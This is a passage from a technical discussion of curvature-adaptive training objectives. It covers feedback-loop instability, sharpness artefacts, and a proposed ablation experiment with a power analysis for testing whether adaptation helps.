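Using curvature estimates only to rank layers is safer than dividing by them. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which studies the fine-tuning of models that link images and text, uses an estimate of each layer's curvature that is always too low. It argues that this is harmless because the method needs only the order of the layers. That holds if the estimate is too low by a similar factor for every layer. But the estimate approximates the Gauss-Newton term, so the order could still be wrong if the residual term matters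 more in some layers than in others.

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable even when the measurements are exact. Suppose the curvature is above its target by 1, and each adjustment of the penalty lowers the curvature by half the measured gap. With fresh measurements, the gap shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With measurements that are three steps old, the adjustments keep lowering the curvature after the gap has closed. The gap swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, and the swings continue to grow. Smaller adjustments would prevent this but would also slow the objective's response.

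Training also has its own feedback loop. At the edge of stability, the optimiser's oscillations hold the sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, regardless of the data. The sharpness that a controller measures there mostly reflects η. If the schedule then lowers η, the sharpness may rise, and the controller would strengthen the penalty in response to a change the user made. The automatic learning-rate rules that Roulet and colleagues tested show how such a loop can fail, because they suppressed the oscillations and the sharpness kept rising as a result.

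Sharpness also depends on how the network is parametrised. SpecDef can raise it many thousandfold without changing any output, and ordinary training can cause smaller changes of the same kind. A controller that uses raw eigenvalues would respond as if the task had changed. Scale-invariant measures reduce this problem, as does measuring curvature along the optimiser's update.

A network can also change its measured curvature without gaining the benefit that the change is supposed to indicate. For example, cross-entropy loss can flatten simply because the network grows more confident. If the probability of the correct class rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this flattening alone can raise a coefficient of 1/sₜ about ninefold. The task that the network has nearly finished learning then gets most of the weight, which makes the network even more confident. A coefficient proportional to sₜ avoids this feedback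 loop, but it would keep favouring data that the network can never predict well, such as examples with wrong labels.

Finally, the designer has to decide whether the optimiser should differentiate through sₜ. Most methods instead treat the coefficients as constants at each step. This saves computation, but the updates may not follow the gradient of any single function, so training may not reliably lower any quantity.

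Differentiating through sₜ restores a well-defined objective, but it can defeat the purpose of adapting to the spectrum. The adaptive penalty of Han and colleagues sets μₜ = L/R, so the penalty term μₜR equals L. The penalty still pushes R down when μₜ is treated as a constant. If the optimiser differentiated through μₜ, the total objective would be 2L, and the penalty would only double the learning rate. With a task weight of 1/sₜ, the optimiser could lower L₁/sₜ by making the task's loss surface sharper, without improving at the task. Differentiating through sₜ also requires third derivatives of the loss whenever sₜ comes from the Hessian.

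### How to test whether adaptation helps

None of the studies above separates the benefit of responding to curvature from the benefit of having a different schedule. An adaptive run uses feedback from curvature measurements to adjust the strength of each term in the objective, but it also differs from a fixed run in the average strength of each term and in how that strength changes over time.

The replay method of Han and colleagues may offer a way to separate them. They recorded the uphill steps of a SAM run, computed their averages and spread over every ten batches, and used steps with the same statistics in a separate SGD run. This raised accuracy only slightly above that of SGD. Adding random noise brought accuracy to 80.1%, close to that of SAM, but noise alone did equally well. Without the noise-only run, the recorded steps would have seemed to explain much of SAM's advantage.

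The same approach would work for an adaptive objective. One could record the coefficients wₖ and μ at every step of an adaptive run, then train new networks with the following alternatives:

| Coefficients in the new run | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Constant, at the best value from an equally large search | Does the adaptive method beat ordinary tuning? |
| Constant, at the adaptive run's average | Does changing the strength over time matter? |
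| Recorded sequence from a run with a different random seed | Does the objective need live measurements, or is the schedule enough? |
| The recorded values in random order | Does the timing of the changes matter? |
| Same rule, with gradient length in place of curvature | Does the Hessian add anything? |

The third comparison determines whether a feedback loop is needed. If a recorded sequence works as well as live measurement, the loop is unnecessary, because a researcher can measure curvature in one small run and reuse the schedule. This is quite likely in standard training, where sharpness largely follows the learning-rate schedule and so takes a similar path in every run.

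Feedback should be most likely to help when something unexpected happens, so the experiment should include runs in which the data change partway through, at a time the recorded schedule doesn't account for. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on a mixture of web text and mathematics, using relative critical sharpness as the signal and the share of web text as the coefficient. They could judge the result by the loss on each kind of text and by benchmark scores, but not by the curvature, because the method is designed to change it.

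All the runs should have the same total compute, including the compute used for measurements, and the same number of trial runs for tuning. The experiment would also need more repetitions than usual. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the true gain is also 0.2 points, detecting the gain with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each kind, while Han and colleagues had three. Repeating the experiment on a rescaled copy of the network that computes the same function would show whether the controller responds to the task or only to how the weights represent it.
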